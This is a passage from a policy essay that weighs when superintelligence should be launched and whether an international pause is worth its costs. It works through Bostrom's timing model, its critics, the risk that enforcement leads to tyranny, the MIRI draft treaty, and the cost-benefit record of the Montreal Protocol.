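Suppose Plan A's ten-year delay lowers the risk from 60 to 15 percent, as in the earlier estimate, by removing about 13 percent of the remaining risk each year. Then p* is 14.8 percent, and the best delay is almost exactly ten years. If the risk starts at 30 percent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is about five years. A strong concern for people now alive is therefore compatible with a long agreement if the danger is great and the agreement works.

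The rule does not postpone superintelligence forever, although one critic argued that it would. The critic reasoned that if the average person always has 40 years left, a model that recommends a three-year delay today will recommend three more years when someone runs it again next year. But the recommended launch date stays the same. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the wait is 8.4 years. The threshold p* depends on the death rate and the speed of safety progress, and neither changes merely because a year has passed.

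The formula can still recommend endless delay in special cases, such as if ordinary medicine had already reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400. Superintelligence could not then add any years of life, so p* would be zero. Bostrom describes a more practical way for a delay to become permanent. The people with power over the decision may usually be neither very old nor very sick, and so prefer to wait for decades. By the time they are old, younger people with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that a single international body with wide discretion over the date would be more vulnerable to it.

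### The deaths that a delay would cause

Bostrom's death rate is too high for estimating how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. His model's rate of 2.5 percent would mean 205 million deaths a year. The model's rate is higher because it gives a person who can expect to live 40 more years the same chance of dying every year, while most such people die in old age.

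The case for a one-year delay depends on how many people would die in that year. At the actual death rate and a 20 percent risk, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points to be justified, rather than 1.9. This is at the lower end of the half-point to one-point range that the economic estimates suggested. The best delay also becomes longer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a constant death rate of 0.76 percent gives a best delay of about 11 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. The real answer would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive become more likely to die as they age. Even so, much of the case for launching quickly at moderate levels of risk comes from a simplification about when people die.

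If superintelligence could end disease and ageing, postponing it by a year would still lead to up to 62 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by holding back medicine, and compares a government that imposed one to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another reader of Bostrom's paper replied that failing to cure a disease is different from causing it. That distinction may matter for assigning blame, but a calculation of lives saved counts both kinds of death equally.

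Barnett concedes that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low, so that a delay could not reduce it much. The rule supports his conclusion if the risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, even with the actual death rate. A year's delay would then remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but it would need to remove about 0.65 to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10 percent, the same rate of progress removes a full point, and only 0.6 is needed. People who care only about the living can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause because they disagree about whether the risk is 5 or 10 percent.

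People may also disagree because of their own age and health. If the launch carries a 20 percent risk, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should accept a year's delay only if it lowers that risk by about 8 points. A healthy 25-year-old would gain from the delay even if the risk did not fall, because they are very unlikely to die during the year. Bostrom also expects people who are poor or unhappy to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to shorten the delay.

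An opposing view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. This would favour a longer delay, because a disaster would still deprive the young of a normal lifespan, while extending the lives of the old would count for less. Bostrom thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they often bring illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might remove both.

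### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom's basic model counts every year of life equally, however far away it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an expected 1,400 years counts as 33 years today, while an expected 40 years counts as 18. If the choice is between launching now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting favors caution here because nearly all the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while a disaster would take away the years that count most.

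Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. This favours an earlier launch and can reverse the effect of discounting, since impatient people do not want to wait for a better life. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If life after the launch is no better than before, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

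Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom allows for this by giving each additional year less value than the one before. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from studies of health decisions. (Jones's much higher values for γ apply to consumption, so the two are not comparable.) With safety research removing 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best delays are:

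| What the calculation includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| All of these, and extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

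The starting risk affects the delay more than any of these adjustments. The risk at launch is also high, with an 18 to 21 percent chance of killing everyone in the last row. If safety research halved the remaining risk each year, the risk at launch would be about 4 percent.

Assuming a better life after superintelligence has a limited effect on the best launch date. Even if that life were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only at a risk below about 34 percent, given a 3 percent discount rate and the same 10 percent rate of safety progress. Above that level, waiting improves people's chance of reaching that life.

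### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Researchers today can only study weaker systems and guess what more powerful ones will be like. Once those exist, researchers can test them directly and perhaps use them to help with the work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress when AGI becomes available, then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

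In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. Safety research cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. A starting risk of 20 percent would fall to 14 percent after 3.6 months and to 10.5 percent after 1.3 years. The best time to launch is at 1.3 years, because after that the risk falls by only about half a percentage point a year. The best pause is also 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, but it is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

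Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take ten years, the starting risk is 20 percent and safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until a powerful system exists and then taking care before deploying it widely.

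This advice depends on an assumed burst of progress that nobody has measured. The model also assumes that researchers who rushed to build AGI would learn as much from it as researchers who had spent ten years preparing. If preparation made the later tests more informative, rushing would make the burst smaller.

The model also treats AGI as harmless until its launch, so in Gan's terms it has a step hazard but no state hazard. In reality, a company could lose control of a system during testing, or a thief could steal it. Bostrom considers other dangers that might arise at this stage, such as new bioweapons or a war. If they doubled the death rate to 5 percent a year, the best pause in the scenario with a 20 percent starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about 7 months.

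Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available, the best pause with a 50 percent starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. A critic objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although it could change the paper's conclusions considerably. In the discussion below the paper, Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a slower schedule. He said this progress had been slow so far, but thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. An agreement that left medical AI free to develop would thus reduce the harm caused by its own delay.

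If systems can be tested, the delay can depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. If AGI is available now and progress follows the earlier schedule, testing raises the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in the middle years is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off with testing in both cases because they wait longest for the systems that look most dangerous.

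For an international agreement, this suggests including conditions for ending the pause, not just an end date, and starting the pause late. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems came close, he thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He is much warier of a complete international ban, which could become permanent, and he lists many other ways a pause could backfire.

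A late pause is also the hardest kind to enforce, because anyone who cheats starts from a more capable system and needs less time to gain a decisive lead. Countries would therefore have to negotiate the agreement and set up monitoring well before the pause began. Bostrom's models have one decision-maker and no rivals, so they include the extra safety from a late pause but not the extra difficulty of enforcing it.

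### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's restriction to people now alive reflects a person-affecting view. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, explains that on such views, how much a person's welfare matters morally depends on when that person exists, or on whether they will exist whatever we choose. These views typically imply that nobody has a duty to create extra people, other things being equal. Impersonal views count future people even if present choices determine whether they will exist. Thornley uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face problems like those of impersonal views or are not very person-affecting.

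If only people alive today count, the main drawback of delaying superintelligence is that those who die during the delay lose their chance of a very long life. If future generations count too, those deaths are still a loss, but later generations can enjoy the benefits of superintelligence. The main drawback is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

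Bostrom took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper about what is lost by delaying technological progress. Bostrom now summarises the paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk to humanity's survival. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be enough to justify it. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future.

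That comparison leaves out other threats to humanity during the delay. Binder (2021) includes them in a simple model. Let b be the yearly probability of extinction from causes other than superintelligence. A successful launch ends this danger, and the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of reaching that point. Waiting then pays as long as

**yearly fall in p > b × (1 − p)**

and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches b/(b + r). This is almost the same rule as Bostrom's, with the risk of extinction in place of the ordinary death rate. If b is 0.1 percent a year, then at a 20 percent risk a year's delay has to lower p by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.9 in Bostrom's model. The same starting risks and rates of progress produce very different delays:

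| Starting risk | Share removed each year | Best delay for people now alive | Risk at launch | Best delay for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 5% | 16 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 1% | None | 20% | 79 years | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 7 years | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 38 years | 0.9% |

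Using the actual death rate narrows the gap, because it lengthens the best delay for people now alive in the third row to roughly a decade. The gap also narrows if the world is more dangerous. When b is 1 percent a year, the best delay for humanity's survival in that row is about 8 years, at which point the risk is 8.7 percent. If b is above about 2.6 percent a year, waiting is not worthwhile, but humanity would then have less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving a century without superintelligence.

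Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival may face a much larger yearly danger than humanity, and so accept a larger risk from AI. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year while humanity's is 0.1 percent, it will launch superintelligence when the risk is about 9 percent, though humanity would do better to wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. An agreement could hold states to the later date, even if none of them would choose it alone.

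### Waiting until 2100

An advocate of a pause posted a simpler impersonal calculation on the forum LessWrong. It assumes a 50 percent chance of success if superintelligence arrives by 2034, and 70 percent if it arrives in 2100. Success is worth 10²⁶ dollars, and the 66-year delay costs 10²⁴ dollars, or 1 percent of that. Failure costs 10¹⁸ dollars, too little to affect the result. The expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars for 2034 and 7 × 10²⁵ for 2100.

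The author chose the 20-point improvement by judgement, but a much smaller one would justify waiting. Because the delay loses only 1 percent of the prize, it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 percent. Another reader objected that civilisation might collapse for good during the delay. The author doubted that this would change the conclusion, and it would do so only if the yearly risk of permanent collapse were above about 0.5 percent.

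The same probabilities favour a launch in 2034 if only people already alive count. In Bostrom's basic model, a 2034 launch would give the average person alive at that time 700 more years of life. If the launch were delayed until 2100, only 19 percent of those people would live to see it, and the average would be about 220 years. Barnett objects that the impersonal calculation treats billions of real people as negligible. Supporters of that calculation could answer that Bostrom's model gives no weight to anyone born later.

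### Whose preferences should set the date?

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, condemns Bostrom's decision to publish the calculation for existing people and leave future generations for later work. Haggstrom thinks policymakers may treat the result as advice, even though Bostrom can say he is only exploring one moral view. He also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live instead of what they want. Many people care about future generations, and he expects the average person to find it absurd to accept even a small risk of human extinction in exchange for a 1,000-year life.

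Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views and thinks the parts are useful to study separately. He accepts that people's concern for their children favours a later launch, but notes that many also have ageing parents who would benefit from an earlier one. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that valuing future people less than present ones is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

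Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, a requirement that is harder to fit into any of these models. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He told one reader that an analyst can work out how different choices would affect people's interests, regardless of who should decide. That is true, but the interests of the old and the young conflict so sharply that an average cannot settle whose should prevail.

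Most people probably hold a view somewhere between the two extremes, and even a little concern for future generations can push the best launch date back by years. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay for people now alive is eight months. If they would give up 1 percent of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 3.4 years and launch at a risk of 14 percent. If they would give up 10 percent, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at 6.4 percent. A few extra years reduce their life expectancy only slightly because the safer launch makes up for most of the deaths during the delay.

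## When the agreement itself causes harm

The last section assumed that somebody can delay AI without doing other damage. An agreement that lasted for decades would need inspectors, control over computing power and ways to punish violators, and governments could misuse all of them. The chance that enforcement leads to a lasting tyranny is the hardest to value of the harms that H covers in the general formula, and some people would consider such a tyranny as bad as extinction.

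### Caplan's estimates of lasting tyranny

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, put numbers on that danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand:

| Assumption | Chance of lasting world tyranny |
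|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork. He reasons from how the totalitarian states of the twentieth century ended. Stalin and Mao were secure in power even while millions starved. Their systems softened when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide that example by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its neighbours, who might eventually overthrow it. A world government would have no neighbours to set such an example or to overthrow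 it.

Caplan's figures do not quite fit the rest of his chapter. He puts the chance of lasting tyranny at 5 percent overall and 25 percent under a single world government, which implies that the chance of such a government is at most 20 percent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means 60 percent, his overall figure should be at least 15 percent.

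An AI agreement between states would leave them independent, and Caplan's figure for a world whose countries stay independent is only 0.1 percent. The worry is that a treaty body might gain more power over time. Caplan imagines this happening with environmental policy. Countries tire of negotiating one problem at a time, sign a single treaty that covers everything, and press the holdouts to join. They end up with an agency that runs much of their economic policy. An agency that controlled computing power could gain similarly broad power.

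By his figures, each percentage point that an agreement adds to the chance of a single world government adds about a quarter of a point to the chance of lasting tyranny. A treaty would therefore have to make world government 20 points more likely to raise the chance of lasting tyranny by 5 points. That would be a very large effect for one treaty, but his estimates cover a thousand years and are a poor guide to the next few decades.

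### How a pause could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could cause harm. Bostrom gives no probability for any of them. Some are risks of campaigning, such as losing credibility after warning of a disaster that does not happen. The possible harms from an agreement itself fall into five groups, and other writers have quantified parts of some of them.

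Development might move to countries that have not signed, or into secret or military programmes. In Gan's simulations, some limits on the leading country alone raised global risk when its rival kept racing. A pause that exempted national security would encourage military work, which is less open to public scrutiny and could help a leader stage a coup. Bostrom notes that a verified ban on all frontier development might avoid this shift to the military. But such a ban would need tighter enforcement, which makes oppression more likely, so a calculation should not assume the worst case of both harms for the same agreement.

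Computing power could accumulate during a pause, and progress might be explosive once the pause ended. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) estimates that hardware would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty, because the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. Better algorithms could matter far more. A 2025 treaty proposal cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. Over ten years that is a factor of about 59,000, or nearly a million when combined with the hardware gains. These figures describe how much easier it would become to build a dangerous system, but not how much the probability of catastrophe would rise.

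Accusations of cheating could start a war. Matthew Barnett adds that member countries might have to fight those that refused to join. Barnett, Belrose and Bostrom don't estimate how likely such wars are. Counting only deaths among people now alive, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity would cancel out a one-point cut in extinction risk. But a country that feared losing an AI race might also attack, so an agreement could lower the overall risk of war.

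A temporary pause could also become permanent. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, making the decision to restart more frightening each year.

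In Bostrom's basic model, the average person now alive gains 1,120 more years of life if AI is launched at a 20 percent risk and 1,232 if it is launched at 12 percent, but has only 40 left under a permanent ban. An agreement that cut the risk from 20 to 12 percent would therefore do these people more harm than good if it had more than a 9.4 percent chance of becoming permanent, even if nobody died during the delay. Barnett's range starts just above that level, but it covers much milder outcomes than a permanent ban. Plan A's ten-year delay would itself nearly meet his definition.

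The last harm is oppression. Barnett argues that training advanced AI will eventually become so cheap that only a global police state could prevent it for more than a few decades. The damage might persist even after such a state lifted the ban, just as decades of communist rule still affect voting in eastern Germany. He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but does not think the evidence shows that one is imminent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that would-be tyrants could capture institutions created to monitor dangerous technology, though it considers such outcomes not particularly likely. However, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Bostrom argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of dangerous technology, not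 only AI.

### A proposal to halt AI for decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would need much of this enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, less than developers used for several existing models. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

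The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on computing power useless. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so monitoring could be narrow. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and then, if necessary, disrupt the work by other means.

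Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that it creates some routes to authoritarian rule. They do not add up these downsides. Their main argument is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict safeguards against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

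That argument leaves out how much of the risk the treaty would remove and how much harm it would do. The rough economic measure used earlier requires each year of delay to reduce extinction risk by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a 20-year halt would have to reduce it by 10 to 20 points. If the baseline risk is 10 percent, the treaty would break even at best. However, the measure gives no weight to future generations, and the authors do not think developers are on course to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, which implies a much higher baseline. They also acknowledge that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not estimate how much further a longer pause would reduce it.

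### Racing can concentrate power too

Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than their treaty does. Katzke and Futerman warned that a race could leave a handful of people with overwhelming power. Scher and colleagues expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and there would be few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control such a system. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, restricts exports and limits the publication of nuclear research, so most of the treaty's enforcement would have precedents.

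They give no probability for either danger, but an agreement could indeed lower the risk of tyranny overall. Suppose a race carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and in 10 percent of the cases where humanity survives, the winner establishes a lasting tyranny. The chance of tyranny is then 8 percent. Now suppose an agreement lowers the extinction risk to 12 percent, but its enforcement system creates a 5 percent chance of tyranny. Its overall effect depends on how much it reduces the danger from whoever eventually builds superintelligence:

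| Share of surviving cases in which the builder becomes a tyrant | Chance of tyranny from the builder | Chance from enforcement | Total | Change from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in a race | 8.8% | 5% | 13.8% | +5.8 points |
| 5% | 4.4% | 5% | 9.4% | +1.4 points |
| 2% | 1.8% | 5% | 6.8% | −1.2 points |

In the first row, the danger from the builder rises slightly because more people survive to live under a tyrant. The agreement lowers the total only if it cuts the builder's share from 10 percent to below 3.4 percent. Time alone would not do that, so countries would have to use the halt to agree on who controls superintelligence and how others could restrain whoever does. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end with a single, globally monitored AI project, which could be safer than a race but would put the technology in one place.

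Caplan gives a reason to think racing is less likely to produce a tyrant. Bostrom had suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, the first country was highly unlikely to keep its monopoly long enough to do so. Chinese laboratories copy American discoveries quickly, which supports him. But he was writing in 2008, and a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

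### How bad would tyranny have to be?

Suppose, after allowing for the danger from racing, an agreement cuts extinction risk from 20 to 12 percent and adds 5 points to the chance of lasting tyranny. Let w be the loss from tyranny divided by the loss from extinction, with both losses measured from a good future. Leaving other costs aside, the agreement is worth having if

**fall in extinction risk > w × rise in tyranny risk**

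Here 8 must be greater than 5w, so the break-even value of w is 1.6. If tyranny is less than 1.6 times as bad as extinction, the agreement does more good than harm. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Fall in extinction risk | Rise in tyranny risk | Break-even value of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 5 points | 1.6 |
| Agreement lowers extinction risk only to 16% | 4 points | 5 points | 0.8 |
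| Agreement lowers extinction risk to 5% | 15 points | 5 points | 3.0 |
| Extinction risk starts at 10% and falls to 6% | 4 points | 5 points | 0.8 |
| Tyranny risk rises less | 8 points | 2 points | 4.0 |
| Tyranny risk rises more | 8 points | 10 points | 0.8 |
| Delay and other costs cancel 3 points of the benefit | 5 points, net | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Agreement makes tyranny less likely | 8 points | −1 point | Worth having at any w |

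If a good future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, a tyranny 1.6 times as bad as extinction has a value of −0.6. Anyone who thinks life under the tyranny would be better than no life at all puts w below 1, and so should favour the agreement in the first row. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though he notes that three-quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, which killed a larger share of its people than any other totalitarian regime.

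The value of w also depends on how long the tyranny lasts. Caplan's estimates cover any world tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years. Such a tyranny would outlast everyone now alive unless medicine greatly extended their lives. But if civilisation could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a thousand-year tyranny followed by a full recovery would spoil only a millionth of its future. Someone who counts future generations should therefore worry mainly about tyrannies that never end, and Caplan does not estimate their probability separately.

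In an online debate, one opponent of a pause put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from an alignment failure at only 1 to 2 percent. Even with the estimates most favorable to a pause, 30 percent and 2 percent, a pause that removed all of the alignment risk would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than a fifteenth as bad as extinction. If the pause instead removed a 20 percent risk, tyranny could be up to two-thirds as bad as extinction with a 30 percent chance of tyranny, or half as bad with a 40 percent chance.

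Another participant asked whether these figures referred to a new world body with military powers or to an ordinary treaty with joint inspections. The opponent mainly had global government in mind. Caplan puts the risk of tyranny at 25 percent under a single world government, which is not far below the opponent's range, but at only 0.1 percent if all countries stay independent. Even if an ordinary treaty added a full 0.1 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would justify it unless tyranny were more than ten times as bad as extinction.

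## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty whose benefits were calculated

Governments had much better evidence when they considered the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, than they have for an AI treaty. Nobody has measured how much an AI treaty would change the risk of extinction or tyranny. Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift upward and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The treaty required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989 and to halve it by 1998. It also froze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

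### The American calculation

The White House Domestic Policy Council wrote in *Stratospheric Ozone* (May 1987) that the aim was a policy whose benefits outweighed its costs, and that inaction could be enormously costly. The White House budget office doubted that strict controls were justified, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted them. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), the dispute ended after the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even by industry's cost estimate.

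EPA published a draft of its own analysis in December 1987, three months before the Senate approved the treaty. The final version was EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The agency valued each death avoided at $3 million, a figure that rose over time with incomes, and discounted later benefits at 2 percent a year. It compared the treaty with no controls and with the same cuts by the United States alone:

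| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2075 | 50% | 27% | 2% |
| Extra skin-cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075 | 3.74 million | 2.54 million | 0.09 million |
| Benefits to Americans born before 2075 | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States until 2075 | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Health benefits to Americans born from 2075 to 2165 | – | $53 billion | $680 billion |

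The treaty's benefits were 170 times its cost. If industry were slow to adopt substitutes, the cost would rise to $40 billion and the ratio would fall to 89.

Avoided deaths make up 96 percent of the benefits, and most of them lie far in the future, so the total depends heavily on the discount rate. Raising the rate from 2 to 6 percent reduces the value of avoiding those deaths from $3,440 billion to $54 billion, but reduces the cost only from $21 billion to $5 billion. If each avoided death is also valued at $2 million instead of $3 million, the benefit falls to $36 billion, which is still about seven times the cost.

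Critics thought the agency had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. Ben Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* estimated that a faster, complete phase-out would cost $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air-conditioning alone. *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, accused the agency of grossly overstating the danger in a later analysis that put the benefits at $8 to $32 trillion. Even Lieberman's highest figure is only a thirty-sixth of the benefits in the 1988 analysis. But someone who accepted his costs, a 6 percent discount rate and a value of $2 million per death could reasonably doubt that the phase-out was worthwhile.

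### Acting alone and acting together

Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost even if no other country had cut them. Sunstein concludes that the treaty therefore did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma. But acting alone would mostly have postponed the damage. According to the EPA estimates he cites, ozone loss by 2100 would have reached 49 percent with American cuts alone and 50 percent with no controls. Under American cuts alone, Americans born before 2075 would have received 38 percent of the benefits they would get from the treaty, and those born in the following 90 years would have received 8 percent.

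Sunstein also writes that countries had no incentive to defect. EPA's table does not show this, because it has no case in which other countries comply and the United States does not. In the nearest case, the United States goes further than the rest and cuts CFC use by 80 percent instead of 50. The deeper cut would bring Americans another $14 billion in benefits and cost them $3 billion to $25 billion, so a country might sensibly have left the later cuts to others.

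The first cuts returned much more per dollar than the later ones. A worldwide freeze on CFCs alone would have given Americans 93 percent of the treaty's benefits for a third of its cost.

### The worldwide sum, ten years later

The treaty that governments signed in 1987 soon became much stricter. In 1990 they agreed to phase out several CFCs completely, and they later added other chemicals. For the tenth anniversary, Environment Canada commissioned a study of the stricter version. Smith, Vodden and colleagues (1997), in *Protocole de Montréal 1987-1997*, estimated its worldwide effects from 1987 to 2060, in 1997 US dollars and at a 5 percent discount rate:

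| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Damage to fisheries avoided | $238 billion |
| Damage to agriculture avoided | $191 billion |
| Damage to materials avoided | $30 billion |
| Cost of replacing the chemicals | $235 billion |
| Skin cancers avoided | 20.6 million |
| Skin-cancer deaths avoided | 333,500 |
| Cataracts avoided | 129 million |

The monetary benefits add up to $459 billion, about twice the cost. This ratio is far below EPA's, mainly because Smith and colleagues put no monetary value on health. They could not find a way to value illness and death that would work for every country. Their count of avoided deaths covers the whole world but is still smaller than EPA's because it stops in 2060, while EPA counted deaths avoided over the full lifetimes of people born before 2075. Extending Smith and colleagues' count to 2070 would have given 498,000 avoided deaths.

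Sunstein, drawing on Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*, adds $333 billion for those deaths and $339 billion for non-fatal cancers and cataracts, which makes the benefits almost five times the cost. However, $333 billion is almost exactly $1 million per death, with no discount for deaths that would have occurred decades later. More than a third of them fall in the 2050s. Discounted at the 5 percent rate applied to the costs, they would be worth perhaps a tenth as much.

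The $459 billion figure is doubtful. Smith and colleagues write that net benefits grow as the discount rate falls, but their tables show the opposite for the effects they priced. The net benefit is $176 billion at 3 percent, $224 billion at 5 percent and $280 billion at 7 percent. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent cuts the costs by two-thirds and the benefits by less than a third, as if most of the benefits came early, which is hard to reconcile with damage that would have grown for decades.

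EPA's later estimates focus mainly on health. In 2020 the agency calculated that the strengthened treaty would prevent 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists call the baseline without the treaty the "world avoided". To simulate it, they assume a rate of growth in emissions and calculate what the extra chlorine would do to the atmosphere.

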